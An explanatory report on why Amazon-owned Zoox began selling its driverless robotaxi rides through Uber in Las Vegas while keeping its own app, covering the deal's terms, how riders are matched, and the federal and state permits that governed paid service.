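# Why Zoox put its robotaxis on Uber as well as on its own app

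## Zoox and its own app before the Uber deal

Zoox is an American company that builds and runs robotaxis, self-driving cars that carry passengers for hire. Amazon has owned it since 2020. Zoox opened its first public service in Las Vegas in September 2025, and for the next fourteen months riders could book only through Zoox's own smartphone app. Since 16 November 2026, people in Las Vegas have also been able to book a Zoox through Uber, under a March 2026 agreement that Zoox described as its first with a third-party platform.

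### Robotaxis and the apps that sell them

Some robotaxi companies keep an employee in the car to watch the software and step in if it fails. In September 2025, Tesla's service in Austin, Texas, still had safety drivers in the front passenger seat, as Mathews (2025) noted in *Amazon-owned Zoox launches free, limited public service in Las Vegas*. Zoox's robotaxis are driverless, meaning they have no such employee on board, and they have no steering wheel.

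Staff in a remote centre help the vehicles. Zoox's chief executive, Aicha Evans, explained the plan to the investor Reid Hoffman some years before the public service opened. The staff can see the video from every vehicle and what its software has recognised in the street. When the software meets something it cannot handle, or predicts that it will have to break a traffic rule, it sends the staff a request. They reply with guidance or permission but do not steer, and the software on board still has to work out whether it is safe to go ahead.

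A robotaxi company can sell rides through its own app, a third-party platform, or both. With its own app, the company takes the request, sends a car, collects the fare and handles complaints. A third-party platform is a ride-hailing app, such as Uber, that sells rides in vehicles other companies run. The platform finds the rider, chooses which vehicle answers the request, and keeps part of the fare as a commission. Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, told Bloomberg in March 2026 that restaurants do something similar. McDonald's and Starbucks take orders in their own apps and also sell through Uber Eats, Uber's food-delivery service.

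### From start-up to Amazon subsidiary

Jesse Levinson, an engineer who had worked on self-driving cars at Stanford University, and Tim Kentley-Klay, an Australian designer, founded Zoox in 2014. Levinson explained their reasoning in a 2021 interview with GeekWire, a technology news site. He said private cars sit idle 96% of the time. Ride-hailing gets more use out of each car, but passengers have to pay a driver, and few people can afford that for every journey. He argued that a shared fleet of self-driving electric cars would solve both problems, and that it needed a new kind of vehicle rather than existing cars fitted with sensors and a computer.

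Zoox's board dismissed co-founder Kentley-Klay in August 2018, and Evans, an executive at the chip maker Intel, took over early the next year. She inherited about 700 employees and a plan to launch a robotaxi service by 2020, according to Axios' *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans talks about solving urban mobility* (2019). At the time, Zoox was testing a prototype of its vehicle on a private track and its software in converted Toyota Highlanders in San Francisco. The public service opened five years later than planned.

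Amazon agreed to buy Zoox in June 2020, but its announcement gave no price. VentureBeat reported that day that neither side had disclosed the terms, and that the Financial Times and The Information put the price at more than $1.2 billion. Silicon Republic's *Amazon has reportedly acquired autonomous car start-up Zoox* (2020) attributes the Financial Times figure to people familiar with the matter. A figure of $1.3 billion also appears without a source, for instance in Masters of Scale's *AI & the future of safety* (2026), a podcast interview with Evans. The two figures hardly conflict, but "more than $1.2 billion" is the better one because it comes from reporting at the time of the sale.

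Under Evans and Levinson, Zoox remained a standalone business focused on carrying people, even though its new owner, Amazon, delivers parcels. Levinson told a conference in December 2025 that the instruction to focus on passengers came from the very top of Amazon, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026*. He also called the business "pretty expensive" and expected its revenue to remain insignificant to Amazon for at least several more years. Asked about funding on the day of the Uber announcement, Evans told Bloomberg that she did not worry about capital at all. A chief executive would be unlikely to say otherwise on television, but given Amazon's patience, a shortage of cash is not an obvious reason for Zoox to have gone to Uber.

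### A vehicle with no front and no driver's seat

Zoox showed its robotaxi to the public in December 2020. The company designed it from the start to carry passengers without a driver. The cabin has no steering wheel or pedals and seats four people in two facing pairs. The body is symmetrical and the vehicle drives equally well in either direction, so it can leave a dead end without turning round. All four wheels steer. The doors open only on the safer side of the street, according to Axios' *Zoox's big bet on robotaxis starts in Las Vegas* (2026). The top speed is 75 miles per hour, though Quartz reports that the vehicle normally travels at 45 or less.

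Cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, sit at the four upper corners, and each corner has a 270-degree view. The battery holds 133 kilowatt-hours, among the largest in the industry when Axios covered the unveiling in *Zoox unveils a modern stagecoach for the driverless era*, and Zoox said it would last 16 hours between charges. A battery that large makes more sense in a taxi than in a family car, because a taxi earns nothing while it charges, whereas most private cars are parked overnight anyway.

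Evans has given safety as another reason for designing the vehicle from scratch. She told Masters of Scale that the safest place in an ordinary car is the front seat, but taxi passengers ride in the back. A new design also let the engineers place the sensors where they wanted them and duplicate critical systems, so the vehicle could keep working if one failed. Car makers might have built the vehicle to order, but Evans told Hoffman that in the early years the response from potential partners was "Are you nuts?", so Zoox makes the vehicles itself.

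The design slowed Zoox down. Federal safety standards for cars are written for vehicles with human drivers, and until the summer of 2026 Zoox had clearance only for research and demonstrations, so it could not charge for rides. Competitors that started with ordinary cars got onto the streets sooner.

### The free service

The Las Vegas service began on 10 September 2025 with five stops: the Resorts World, Luxor and New York-New York hotels, the entertainment complex Area15, and the golf venue Topgolf. Riders used the Zoox app to book trips between any two stops. Zoox posted staff at the stops to help people in and out, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Robotaxi Rides to Public in Las Vegas* (2025). A company spokesperson told Mathews that the fleet had about 50 vehicles, most in Las Vegas and the rest in San Francisco.

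This was closer to a free shuttle than to a taxi service. Levinson promised more stops within months, and the eventual goal was a service that moved as freely around the city as Uber or Lyft, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Zoox launches its Las Vegas robotaxi service* (2025). It had grown to seven stops when a GeekWire writer tried it during this first phase. The writer considered the small service area a major downside and found the cabin more utilitarian than luxurious.

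Zoox then launched in San Francisco on 18 November 2025 with a programme called Zoox Explorers. Riders could enter a street address or drop a pin on the map within an area covering most of the SoMa, Mission and Design District neighbourhoods, ABC7 News reported in *Zoox autonomous taxis welcoming first riders in San Francisco* (2025). The rides were also free, but people first had to join a waitlist in the app. Zoox admitted them based on their location and how many vehicles it had added, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco* (2025).

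By the time of the Uber agreement on 11 March 2026, Zoox had carried more than 300,000 riders and driven over one million driverless miles, according to company figures reported by Quartz. The mileage figure was already a little out of date, since Levinson had announced the millionth mile in early December. If nearly all the riders came after the Las Vegas opening, Zoox averaged roughly 1,600 a day across both cities.

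The 300,000 riders who paid nothing are weak evidence of how many people would have used the same app to pay a normal fare. Many were presumably tourists on the Las Vegas Strip taking a free trip in an odd-looking vehicle. Zoox does not seem to have been short of people who wanted to try it, though. In the Masters of Scale interview, a couple of months after the agreement, Evans put the waitlist at roughly 500,000 people, against close to 400,000 who had ridden. Joining the waitlist was also free, but with more people waiting than it had ever carried, Zoox looked at least as short of vehicles as of customers. That makes its decision to look for riders on Uber less obvious than it first appears.

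### What an own app demands

Zoox describes itself as vertically integrated, meaning that it designs and builds its vehicles, operates its depots and runs its app itself. Other companies divide these jobs among suppliers and partners. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, buys its cars from manufacturers and has contractors run its depots. Axios judged that Zoox's approach could eventually bring larger profits but risked giving the company more to get right, including many things unrelated to driving.

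When Hoffman asked how Zoox thought about its users, Evans began with the question "How does the rider know we exist?" In a city of commuters, a company can hope to introduce itself to each customer only once. Las Vegas is harder because so many people on the Strip are visitors who will leave in a few days, and each new group has to hear of Zoox and download an app for a short stay.

Zoox also has to handle dispatch, which means deciding which vehicle goes to which rider. Empty cars have to be sent towards places where requests are about to come in, while some are held back for charging and cleaning. This is fairly easy with fixed stops and a small fleet, but harder when a crowd leaves a stadium. Evans conceded to Bloomberg that Zoox was only starting to deal with large events, which she said Uber could handle easily.

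Picking up a rider takes more care without a human driver, who can wave, phone or pull forward a few metres. Zoox made this easier by using fixed stops with staff on hand. Its app also has a feature called Find My Zoox, which lets riders choose a light and sound signal to identify their vehicle in a crowd. With no driver to notice a spilled drink or a forgotten phone, interior cameras check the cabin between rides. Riders also need a person to talk to when something goes wrong during a trip, and the GeekWire writer thought emergency help seemed easier to reach in a Waymo.

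Payment was the only part of the service that Zoox had not yet tried with the public. Because its rides were free, it had not had to set prices, give refunds or deal with stolen cards. It also had not found out at what fare riders would go back to Uber.

Much of this work costs nearly as much for fifty vehicles as for several thousand. The app has to work on every phone, and support staff have to answer at night, no matter how few cars are running. Zoox's fleet was small, so its cost per ride must have been high, although the company has not published the figures needed to calculate it.

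### What Zoox had said about selling rides itself

Zoox planned to sell its own rides years before it offered any. At the unveiling in December 2020, it said that people would book through "a dedicated app" at prices competitive with Uber's and Lyft's, according to Domus' *Amazon’s Zoox unveils its first fully autonomous robotaxi* (2020). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported the same plan, with San Francisco and Las Vegas as likely first cities and other countries to follow. The interview description on Metacast's page for *Zoox CEO Aicha Evans (EXTENDED VERSION)* (2022) credits Evans with a plan to make Zoox "a global ride hailing giant", though the wording is the programme's and may not be hers. At the Las Vegas launch, Levinson still compared Zoox's future fares with "other ride hailing options".

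Uber is a rival in all of these statements, but none of them commits Zoox to selling rides only through its own app. The nearest thing to such a commitment comes from an interviewer, Ed Ludlow of Bloomberg. On the day of the announcement, he reminded Evans that she had always described Zoox as owning the vehicle, the app and the service, and asked what had changed. "That hasn't changed," she said, adding that she had also told him Zoox would be practical about how it went to market. Her answer was literally true, since Zoox was keeping its app in both cities, but Zoox would no longer be the only seller of its rides.

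## What the agreement covers and how Uber riders get a Zoox

### The announcement of 11 March 2026

Zoox and Uber announced in a joint press release that Uber would start selling Zoox rides in Las Vegas "this summer" and in Los Angeles by mid-2027. Zoox would keep taking bookings in its own app in both cities. The agreement lasts several years, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Strikes Deal With Amazon’s Zoox to Offer Robotaxi Rides* (2026), though the companies gave no end date. It does not cover San Francisco, the other city where Zoox was already carrying public passengers.

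The companies promised fairly little to Uber riders, who would have "the opportunity to be matched with a Zoox robotaxi on eligible trips". The release did not define an eligible trip.

Both chief executives talked about reaching more people. Evans said the partnership was a chance to make self-driving cars a bigger part of daily life. She said Zoox would offer something different to "those who already know and love the convenience of riding with Uber". Khosrowshahi praised Zoox's vehicle, technology and commitment to safety, and said the two companies would "introduce more riders to the future of mobility".

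Neither of them mentioned money in the release. Commercial reasons are plausible but have to be inferred. Uber could find passengers for vehicles that would otherwise stand empty, or spare Zoox the cost of introducing itself to each new group of tourists. The most practical advantage Evans mentioned that day, in her Bloomberg interview, was how easily Uber handles large events.

### What the companies did not disclose

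The largest gap in the disclosed terms is the commission. Uber and Zoox did not say how they would divide the fare. Bloomberg noted in March that they had not said whether Uber customers would pay a fare at all, and every Zoox ride was still free at the time.

The release also discloses no volume commitment by either company. Zoox may have promised Uber a minimum number of vehicles or hours, and Uber may have promised Zoox a minimum number of trips, but the public can't tell. If Zoox has to supply a fixed number of vehicles, it must send them to Uber's customers even on a night when its own app has more requests than it can serve. Otherwise, it can send Uber its spare vehicles and withdraw them when its own customers need them.

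The companies also did not say who sets the fare, who pays when a vehicle drives empty to a pickup, or what Zoox learns about the riders Uber sends it. Companies usually keep such terms private, but without them outsiders can't tell whether Zoox got a good deal.

### Booking through Uber

Uber added Zoox in Las Vegas on Monday 16 November, missing the planned summer launch. Zoox had received federal permission to charge fares only around the end of July, and its paid rides were to begin the following month, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s Zoox to start paid robotaxi rides in Vegas next week* (2026).

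A rider opens the Uber app, enters a destination and picks a type of ride, just as before. Five types can produce a Zoox, according to Technopolis News' *Zoox robotaxis join the Uber app in Las Vegas* (2026):

- UberX, the standard service
- Comfort, which offers roomier cars
- Electric
- Comfort Electric
- Wait & Save, which is cheaper for people willing to wait longer

Uber's customers can ride in a Zoox, but none of these lets them request one, and the app has no button for it. This is a little at odds with the March announcement, in which Khosrowshahi called the Zoox "unlike any other vehicle on the planet".

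After a rider requests a trip, Uber chooses the vehicle. It can send a Zoox only if the trip falls within the area Zoox serves for Uber and a Zoox is free and reasonably close. Otherwise the rider gets a human driver or another company's robotaxi. The area includes parts of Las Vegas, including the Strip, downtown and the Arts District, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Uber запустил поездки на роботакси Amazon без руля и педалей* (2026).

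The companies have not said how Uber chooses between a Zoox and a human driver who could arrive sooner, or how many Zoox vehicles take Uber requests. Khosrowshahi told investors that the robotaxi fleets on Uber in Las Vegas would start small and grow over the following months, Technopolis News reported. An Uber customer's chance of getting a Zoox on any one trip was therefore probably low at first, but there are no figures to estimate it from.

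Riders can improve their odds of getting a Zoox by opening "Account", then "Settings", then "Ride Preferences", and switching on "Autonomous vehicles". Uber gives these steps on its help page for Motional, a Hyundai-owned robotaxi company that joined the app in Las Vegas in March. Kommersant noted that the setting does not guarantee a Zoox. It applies to self-driving cars in general, and even a car with no human operator could be a Motional. *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Broderick, 2026) reported that Motional removed the operators from its Uber service in early December.

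Turning the setting on raises a rider's chance of getting a robotaxi, but leaving it off does not appear to rule one out. Some riders who never thought about robotaxis may therefore be offered a Zoox, which has no driver or steering wheel. They can probably decline it, because Uber's page on Motional's robotaxis tells riders that "you can choose to accept the ride", and it would be strange to offer that choice for Motional's Hyundais, which have steering wheels, but not for a Zoox. However, the launch reports in Technopolis News and Kommersant do not mention a right to decline a Zoox.

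Riders pay nothing extra for a Zoox. Presumably they pay whatever Uber charges for the type of ride they requested. If so, the same trip in the same vehicle could cost less for a customer who chose Wait & Save than for one who chose Comfort. The companies have not said whether Zoox's share changes with the fare or whether Uber pays it a fixed amount per trip. This would matter to Zoox, because driving from the Luxor to downtown costs it the same whichever fare the rider pays.

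### Boarding, support and repairs

Passengers get everything built into the vehicle, such as the face-to-face seating, whichever app they use. Uber riders may not get features that depend on the Zoox app. To use Find My Zoox, for example, a rider chooses a signal in the Zoox app, so Uber's app would need an equivalent. The early coverage of the launch doesn't describe one. Its absence would be a small nuisance on a quiet street, but a larger one outside a casino, where several identical vehicles may be waiting for different people.

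The rest of the process may well resemble Motional's on Uber. A Motional rider checks the number plate against the one in the Uber app, taps a button to unlock the car, and has seven minutes to get in. Riders who need help during the trip contact support through the app. With Zoox, Uber may answer questions about fares while Zoox's remote staff deal with the vehicle. The procedure may differ, though, because Zoox's cabin is different from Motional's.

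Uber does maintenance and other work for some of the robotaxi companies on its app, but it will not do this for Zoox in Las Vegas, according to Technopolis News. Zoox therefore has to look after its own vehicles, including those that carry Uber's customers. This fits Evans's claim in March that Zoox's model had not changed, since Zoox still runs the fleet and has handed over only part of the selling.

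The arrangement also limits what Zoox saves. A robotaxi company that lets Uber find the passengers and service the cars can enter a city with few staff of its own. Zoox still needs its depots and mechanics in Las Vegas, as well as staff to run the app it is keeping. Any financial benefit from Uber therefore has to come mainly from extra rides.

### The same trip in the Zoox app

Riders who book through Zoox's own app know they will get a Zoox. They download the app, create an account, walk to a pickup point and request a ride, as Las Vegas Then and Now's *Zoox Robotaxis in Las Vegas* explains. The guide lists sixteen stops, up from the original five. They include the Sphere, the convention centre and the airport, which Zoox added in September 2026, according to Fox Business' *Zoox launches robotaxi service at Las Vegas airport* (2026).

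Any car the app sends will be a Zoox, but one may not be available. Mario Herger, who writes about self-driving cars, rode from the Aria hotel to the Wynn on 5 September 2026. In *Zoox Ride in Las Vegas from Aria to Wynn on 09/05/2026*, Herger (2026) wrote that demand was still high even though the rides were no longer free, and that the app kept showing that no vehicles were available. The writer at Las Vegas Then and Now got a ride from the airport to the Bellagio after waiting 35 minutes.

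Uber customers will almost always get a car, because human drivers fill in when no Zoox is nearby, but they may have to make many trips before they get a Zoox. Uber is the better choice for someone who just wants to get to dinner. A tourist who has come to try a Zoox would do better with the Zoox app, though they may have to wait.

Booking through Uber may also be cheaper. The airport ride cost $28, about the same as a taxi and slightly more than ride-hailing. If Zoox's own fares are generally higher than Uber's, some people could pay less for a Zoox by booking through Uber, if Uber happened to match them with one. But one ride is weak evidence, the writer took it before Zoox appeared on Uber, and both companies can change their prices at any time.

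It is also unclear how many trips a rider could book on both apps. Downtown and the Arts District are in the area Kommersant described for Uber, but they are not among the sixteen stops in the guide to Zoox's app. Zoox may have expanded its own service between the two accounts, or Uber's customers may be able to book rides in places where Zoox's own customers cannot yet. The airport is on the list of Zoox stops, but Kommersant did not name it as part of the Uber area. Kommersant's list was not exhaustive, so the airport may still be included.

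Uber plans to let customers request a self-driving car more directly. Khosrowshahi told investors on the company's third-quarter earnings call that it would add a dedicated autonomous option "as availability and reliability improve", Technopolis News reported. Waiting is sensible because an option that usually found no car would annoy customers and draw attention to Uber's shortage of self-driving cars.

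As Khosrowshahi described it, a dedicated option would let riders choose between a self-driving car and a human driver, but Uber could still decide which robotaxi company got the trip. Riders might therefore not be able to choose a Zoox. This would suit Uber, which wants to be able to send any suitable vehicle, better than Zoox, which spent years designing a vehicle that people would notice.

### The agreement with MGM Resorts

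Uber and Zoox also announced a multi-year agreement with MGM Resorts International, which operates the Bellagio, the MGM Grand and several other large hotels on the Strip. It makes the two companies the ride-hailing and robotaxi partners for MGM's Las Vegas properties. They will work on pickup and drop-off points and on signs that help guests find the robotaxis, according to Technopolis News.

Pickup signs matter at Strip hotels because the buildings are enormous and have several entrances, so a guest can easily end up at the wrong one. Passengers have to know where to stand, since there is no driver they can phone to agree on a different door.

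Zoox already stopped at MGM hotels before the new agreement. Two of its five original stops, the Luxor and New York-New York, are MGM properties, as are seven of the sixteen in the later guide. The new agreement is therefore mainly about making Zoox easier to find for people inside the hotels.

In an earlier hotel deal, Resorts World Las Vegas (2025) named Zoox its official robotaxi partner in May 2025, before the public service opened. The resort promised Zoox a dedicated pickup point with its name on it and space for a promotional display inside. It called the deal the first official agreement between a robotaxi company and a Las Vegas resort. At the time, Zoox's own app was the only one for booking its rides. At MGM's hotels, Zoox shares the partnership with Uber, so guests may well book with the Uber app already on their phone.

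Technopolis News does not report any term that keeps other robotaxi companies out of MGM's hotels. Hotels use "partner" loosely in their marketing, and here it may mean only better signs and a good place to stop.

### A second way to sell rides

Several writers have treated the Uber deal as a change of direction for Zoox. De Alba (2026), in *Zoox Robotaxis to Debut on Uber App in Las Vegas*, called it a new distribution strategy. Singh (2026), in *Uber Quit Building Robotaxis. Now It Wants Every Robotaxi on Uber*, wrote that Zoox had opened a "carefully controlled ecosystem" to Uber. Both descriptions are fair, but both could describe three different decisions. Zoox could have closed its app and sold rides only through Uber. It could have given Uber exclusive bookings in a given city. Or it could have kept its app and added Uber as a second way to book a ride.

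Zoox kept its own app when it agreed to offer rides through Uber. Riders can still book through the Zoox app in Las Vegas, and in its March release Zoox committed to using both apps in Los Angeles. It planned to begin carrying employees and their families and friends there before the end of 2026. Commercial service and rides through Uber were both expected in 2027, subject to permits. In August, five months after the Uber announcement, Axios still described Zoox's business model as "self-sufficient".

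The deal is more of a shift for Uber than for Zoox. In Austin and Atlanta, Uber matches riders with Waymo's robotaxis under an exclusive arrangement that ends in January 2028, and Technopolis News presented the Zoox deal as a move away from that model. With Zoox, Uber accepted from the start that its supplier would also sell rides to the same public in the same city.

Singh argued that Khosrowshahi wants robotaxi companies to compete over the car while Uber controls the passenger, the booking, the dispatch and the payment. A Zoox ride booked through Uber fits that description. When the same passenger books through Zoox's app, Zoox controls all four.

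The agreement could still include a narrower kind of exclusivity, in which Zoox keeps its own app but agrees not to sell rides through Lyft, Uber's main American competitor. The companies have announced no such term, but they have published so little of the contract that one may exist. Because Zoox is keeping its app, it will still have its own accounts, payment system and customers whenever the contract ends, which gives it a fallback if the Uber arrangement disappoints.

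## Permission to charge fares in Las Vegas and Los Angeles

When Zoox and Uber announced their agreement in March 2026, Zoox did not yet have federal permission to charge for rides. To sell rides through Uber that summer, it therefore needed approval from federal regulators and then from Nevada's.

### Three different permissions

A headline about Zoox winning "approval" can refer to any of three approvals. Two come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes and enforces the federal safety standards for cars.

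| Permission | Who grants it | What it allows | Zoox's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration exemption | NHTSA | Free public rides in a vehicle that does not meet every safety standard | Ran for a year from August 2025 |
| Commercial exemption | NHTSA | Paid service in such a vehicle, if the state agrees | In force since 31 July 2026 |
| Permit to carry paying passengers | The state | Fares in that state | Has it in Nevada, not in California |

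Federal law bars a company from building a car for American roads or putting it on the market unless the car meets every applicable safety standard. Manufacturers certify compliance themselves. Waymo's current fleet is mainly converted ordinary cars that still have their steering wheels, pedals and mirrors, so they generally need no exemption. Zoox's vehicles lack this equipment and therefore need federal approval, as Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explained.

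Zoox at first certified that its vehicle met federal safety standards. NHTSA asked for the basis of the certification and opened a formal inquiry in March 2023. According to NHTSA's account, its staff inspected two of the vehicles and in December 2024 sent Zoox a report listing multiple apparent failures to meet the standards. Zoox then applied for an exemption. In its 2025 application, it maintained that it had certified the vehicle in good faith, but recognised NHTSA's view that the standards required hand and foot controls, windshield wipers and mirrors.

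An exemption let Zoox put its cars on the road without first proving that a driverless car doesn't need mirrors, though mirrors seem to have little use in one.

### A year of free rides

NHTSA (2025) granted Zoox the demonstration exemption on 4 August 2025, two months after the company requested it. The agency had already used the same power to exempt 347 imported self-driving vehicles between 2016 and 2024. Zoox's exemption was the first for self-driving vehicles built in the United States.

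Zoox could carry the public but could not do so "in exchange for revenue-generating fares". Uber could hardly have sold Zoox rides under that condition either. NHTSA also set limits on how the vehicles operated:

- They could go no faster than 45 miles per hour in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, and 25 in San Francisco.
- Zoox could run no more than 50 at a time until it had reported on a full month of operation and met with the agency.
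- A trained remote assistant had to be on duty at all times, ready to make any vehicle stop or pull over.
- Staff could drive a vehicle remotely only for short tasks such as recovering it or moving it out of the way.
- The vehicles could not operate in heavy rain, heavy smoke or winds above 25 miles per hour.

Zoox had to report a crash within one business day. If a vehicle sat in a traffic lane for more than two minutes and could not move without help, Zoox had five business days to report it. Zoox also had to send NHTSA each vehicle's monthly mileage.

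This exemption expired on 4 August 2026. Without a renewal or a commercial exemption by then, Zoox would have had to stop even its free rides.

### The commercial exemption

Zoox petitioned for a commercial exemption on 22 August 2025, before its Las Vegas service opened to the public, according to PRIA's summary of the case, *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules*. It asked to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles in each 12-month period for two years. NHTSA (2025) announced the petition in September and said it might ask for more information before inviting public comments. Zoox answered the agency's questions in January 2026.

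Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Levinson expected paid rides to begin in Las Vegas in early 2026 and in the San Francisco Bay Area later that year, subject to federal and state approval. NHTSA (2026) did not open the petition for public comment until 11 March, with a deadline of 10 April. Zoox and Uber also announced their agreement on 11 March. The timing may have been a coincidence, but it means that they promised a summer launch when the comment period on the exemption had only just begun.

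NHTSA can grant an exemption if it is consistent with the public interest and the aims of the vehicle safety law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported Zoox in its *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition*, arguing that self-driving cars could save lives and benefit people who cannot drive. The agency announced its approval on 30 July 2026. The exemption took effect the next day, four days before the demonstration exemption expired, and runs until 31 July 2028.

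The exemption covers parts of eight standards, which deal with windshield defrosting, windshield wipers, lamps and reflectors, rear visibility, brakes, injuries from hitting the interior, window glass, and the protection of occupants in a crash. The vehicle still needs brakes, for example, but not a brake pedal.

NHTSA (2026) reasoned that requiring full compliance would keep Zoox from deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that Zoox's systems "exceed the equivalent performance requirements of a compliant vehicle" (Carrier Management, 2026). He added that the agency still wanted to make sure the automated driving system would operate appropriately. The safety finding therefore seems to rest mainly on the vehicle's equipment and much less on how well the software drives.

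There are no federal standards for the software yet. Morrison expects NHTSA to develop the first ones by the end of the Trump administration. In the meantime, NHTSA will issue Zoox "Operational Authorizations", which it can update and expand as the technology matures.

According to Carrier Management, Zoox must also report crashes and inappropriate stops on the road, publish maps of where the vehicles operate, and keep all its remote operators in the United States. It cannot sell the vehicles to the public. NHTSA will adjust these conditions according to how the vehicles behave, and Morrison said the agency could withdraw the exemption if it saw "major safety issues".

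Press reports differ on the vehicle limit. The Associated Press gave it as 2,500 over two years, but Smart Cities Dive, citing NHTSA's press release, gave it as 2,500 a year, or 5,000 over the two years. The difference has not mattered so far, because Zoox had only 105 vehicles in July.

The exemption's end date, July 2028, may matter more, because the multi-year Uber agreement could run past it. To keep running these vehicles after that, Zoox will need either another exemption or new standards that its vehicle meets. NHTSA has proposed changing some rules written for human drivers, including the one on brake pedals.

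### The argument over safety data

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, complained of "lots of promises" with no data behind them (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*, Associated Press).

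The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, complains that most robotaxi companies do not report how many miles their vehicles drive, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. There is also no clear standard for which incidents to report. Robotaxi companies report many minor bumps that human drivers would not, which can make robotaxis look worse than they are.

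NHTSA has more data than the public because it required Zoox to report both crashes and mileage during the demonstration year. Even a complete record could reveal recurring driving mistakes but would cover too few miles to show whether Zoox's vehicles are less likely than human drivers to kill someone. American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, and Zoox had driven only a little over one million driverless miles by March 2026.

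In June 2026, a Zoox vehicle drove into heavy smoke at an active emergency scene in Las Vegas, according to Fox Business' *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*. The demonstration exemption prohibited driving in heavy smoke, although it made some allowance for conditions a vehicle encountered unexpectedly.

In July, Morrison wrote to self-driving vehicle developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of police and other emergency workers. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles for a software update, saying they might not detect heavy smoke. NHTSA granted the commercial exemption before the end of the month.

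Evans told Fox Business that such incidents were "rare edge cases" that the company learned from. She also agreed that self-driving vehicles should be regulated. Any one car rarely comes across a fire, but a fleet of several thousand would do so regularly, and most human drivers know to stay out of the smoke.

Morrison responded to doubts about safety by saying that NHTSA investigates problems quickly and orders recalls when necessary. This does not really address Kurdock's objection, which was about the evidence available before approval. The Operational Authorizations address it better, provided NHTSA expands them only when Zoox's record supports it.

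### Nevada and the wait until November

The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Issuance and scope of permit* (2021) requires any company that uses an app to connect passengers with driverless vehicles to have a permit from the Nevada Transportation Authority. Zoox applied to run up to 100 vehicles in its first twelve months, according to the authority's *Notice of Application* (2025). While that application was pending, the authority's *Order and Permit* (18 June 2025) allowed Zoox to run up to 65 vehicles for "free rides only".

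A spokeswoman for the authority told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that Zoox would receive the permit for paid rides once it had submitted several compliance items. The permit would cover up to 100 vehicles, far fewer than the federal limit allowed.

Paid rides began on 10 August, eleven days after NHTSA announced the commercial exemption. Fares were slightly higher than those for standard Uber and Lyft trips, according to TechSpot's *Zoox is taking on Waymo in San Francisco with free rides* (2026).

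The airport service that followed in early September was Zoox's first, according to *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone* (Williams, 2026). Robotaxi companies need both a state permit and the county aviation department's permission to serve the airport.

Uber applied for its own Nevada permit through a subsidiary, Aviari Services, on 10 July, four months after the Zoox announcement, according to the Nevada Transportation Authority's *Meeting Notice and Agenda* (2026). A group of Las Vegas taxi companies protested, arguing that Uber, Waymo and Tesla were together asking for far more vehicles than the roughly 3,530 taxis authorised in the county. They also cited safety incidents involving other robotaxi companies.

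The authority's chairman, Vaughn Hartung, rejected the protest on 14 August. He ruled that state law barred the authority from applying taxi rules to robotaxi companies. He also found that another operator's safety record was not a criterion for issuing a first permit. The authority had already applied the same reasoning to Waymo's record in Waymo's own case. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles handles requirements for the driving technology. A Nevada permit to carry passengers is therefore weak evidence that a company's cars drive well.

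The Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) announced that its three commissioners unanimously approved Uber's application on 20 August, allowing up to 1,000 driverless vehicles in Clark County during the first twelve months. These will not necessarily be Zoox vehicles, as the authority's order names neither Zoox nor Motional, another Uber partner. The website Live in the Future (2026) linked the permit to Uber's partnerships with both companies. That is plausible, but the site is not a careful source, as it put the county's approved total at 8,100 robotaxis when its own figures add up to 7,100.

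Uber's permit probably does not free Zoox from its own limit of 100 vehicles. Under the Nevada Administrative Code's *Use of vehicles beyond scope of authority prohibited* (2018), a robotaxi company may not use its vehicles beyond its own authority, even if a broker resells the rides. If that rule covers sales through Uber, Zoox would need a larger permit before putting several hundred vehicles on the app.

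Uber could not start immediately after the approval because Aviari still had to meet the conditions for getting the permit. It had to submit its fares, proof of insurance and inspection papers for each vehicle, and tell the authority when its app was ready for review. The order prepared for the August meeting gave Aviari 120 days to do this, or until 18 December if the commissioners issued the order that day. Zoox appeared on Uber 88 days after the vote.

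The permits and Zoox's plans explain fairly well why its own app came before Uber. Nobody could charge for a Zoox ride until the end of July. Zoox had long planned to charge fares itself in Las Vegas, and its state application was well advanced, so it started with its own app. This also gave it three months to test fares and refunds before Uber's customers arrived. Uber's permit could not have come before 20 August, which left about a month of summer to meet the conditions and launch.

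The reason for the rest of the delay is less clear, as the companies have not explained why they chose mid-November. Possible reasons include Nevada's paperwork, the work of connecting the two companies' systems, and a wish to let Zoox's paid service settle down. Motional's experience suggests that Uber's permit mattered, since Motional's cars on Uber went driverless only after Uber had its approval.

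### What Zoox still needs in California

California divides the decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test driverless vehicles on public roads, and later whether it may deploy them commercially. The California Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service, including fares.

Zoox has the California DMV's permission for driverless testing and takes part in the California Public Utilities Commission's pilot programme, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo* (2026). The commission's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2025) lets Zoox take part in pilots with and without a driver until 21 December 2027. Together, these permissions allow Zoox to offer free rides, but to charge fares it needs a deployment permit from the DMV and further approval from the commission.

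Zoox had applied for the deployment permit by September 2026, TechSpot reported. Carly Wyatt, Zoox's vice president of communications and marketing, told The New York Times that getting permission was "a couple-month process". In late November, Zoox was charging for rides in Las Vegas but still running an early rider programme in San Francisco. Levinson hoped to start charging in the Bay Area during 2026, but that will almost certainly not happen.

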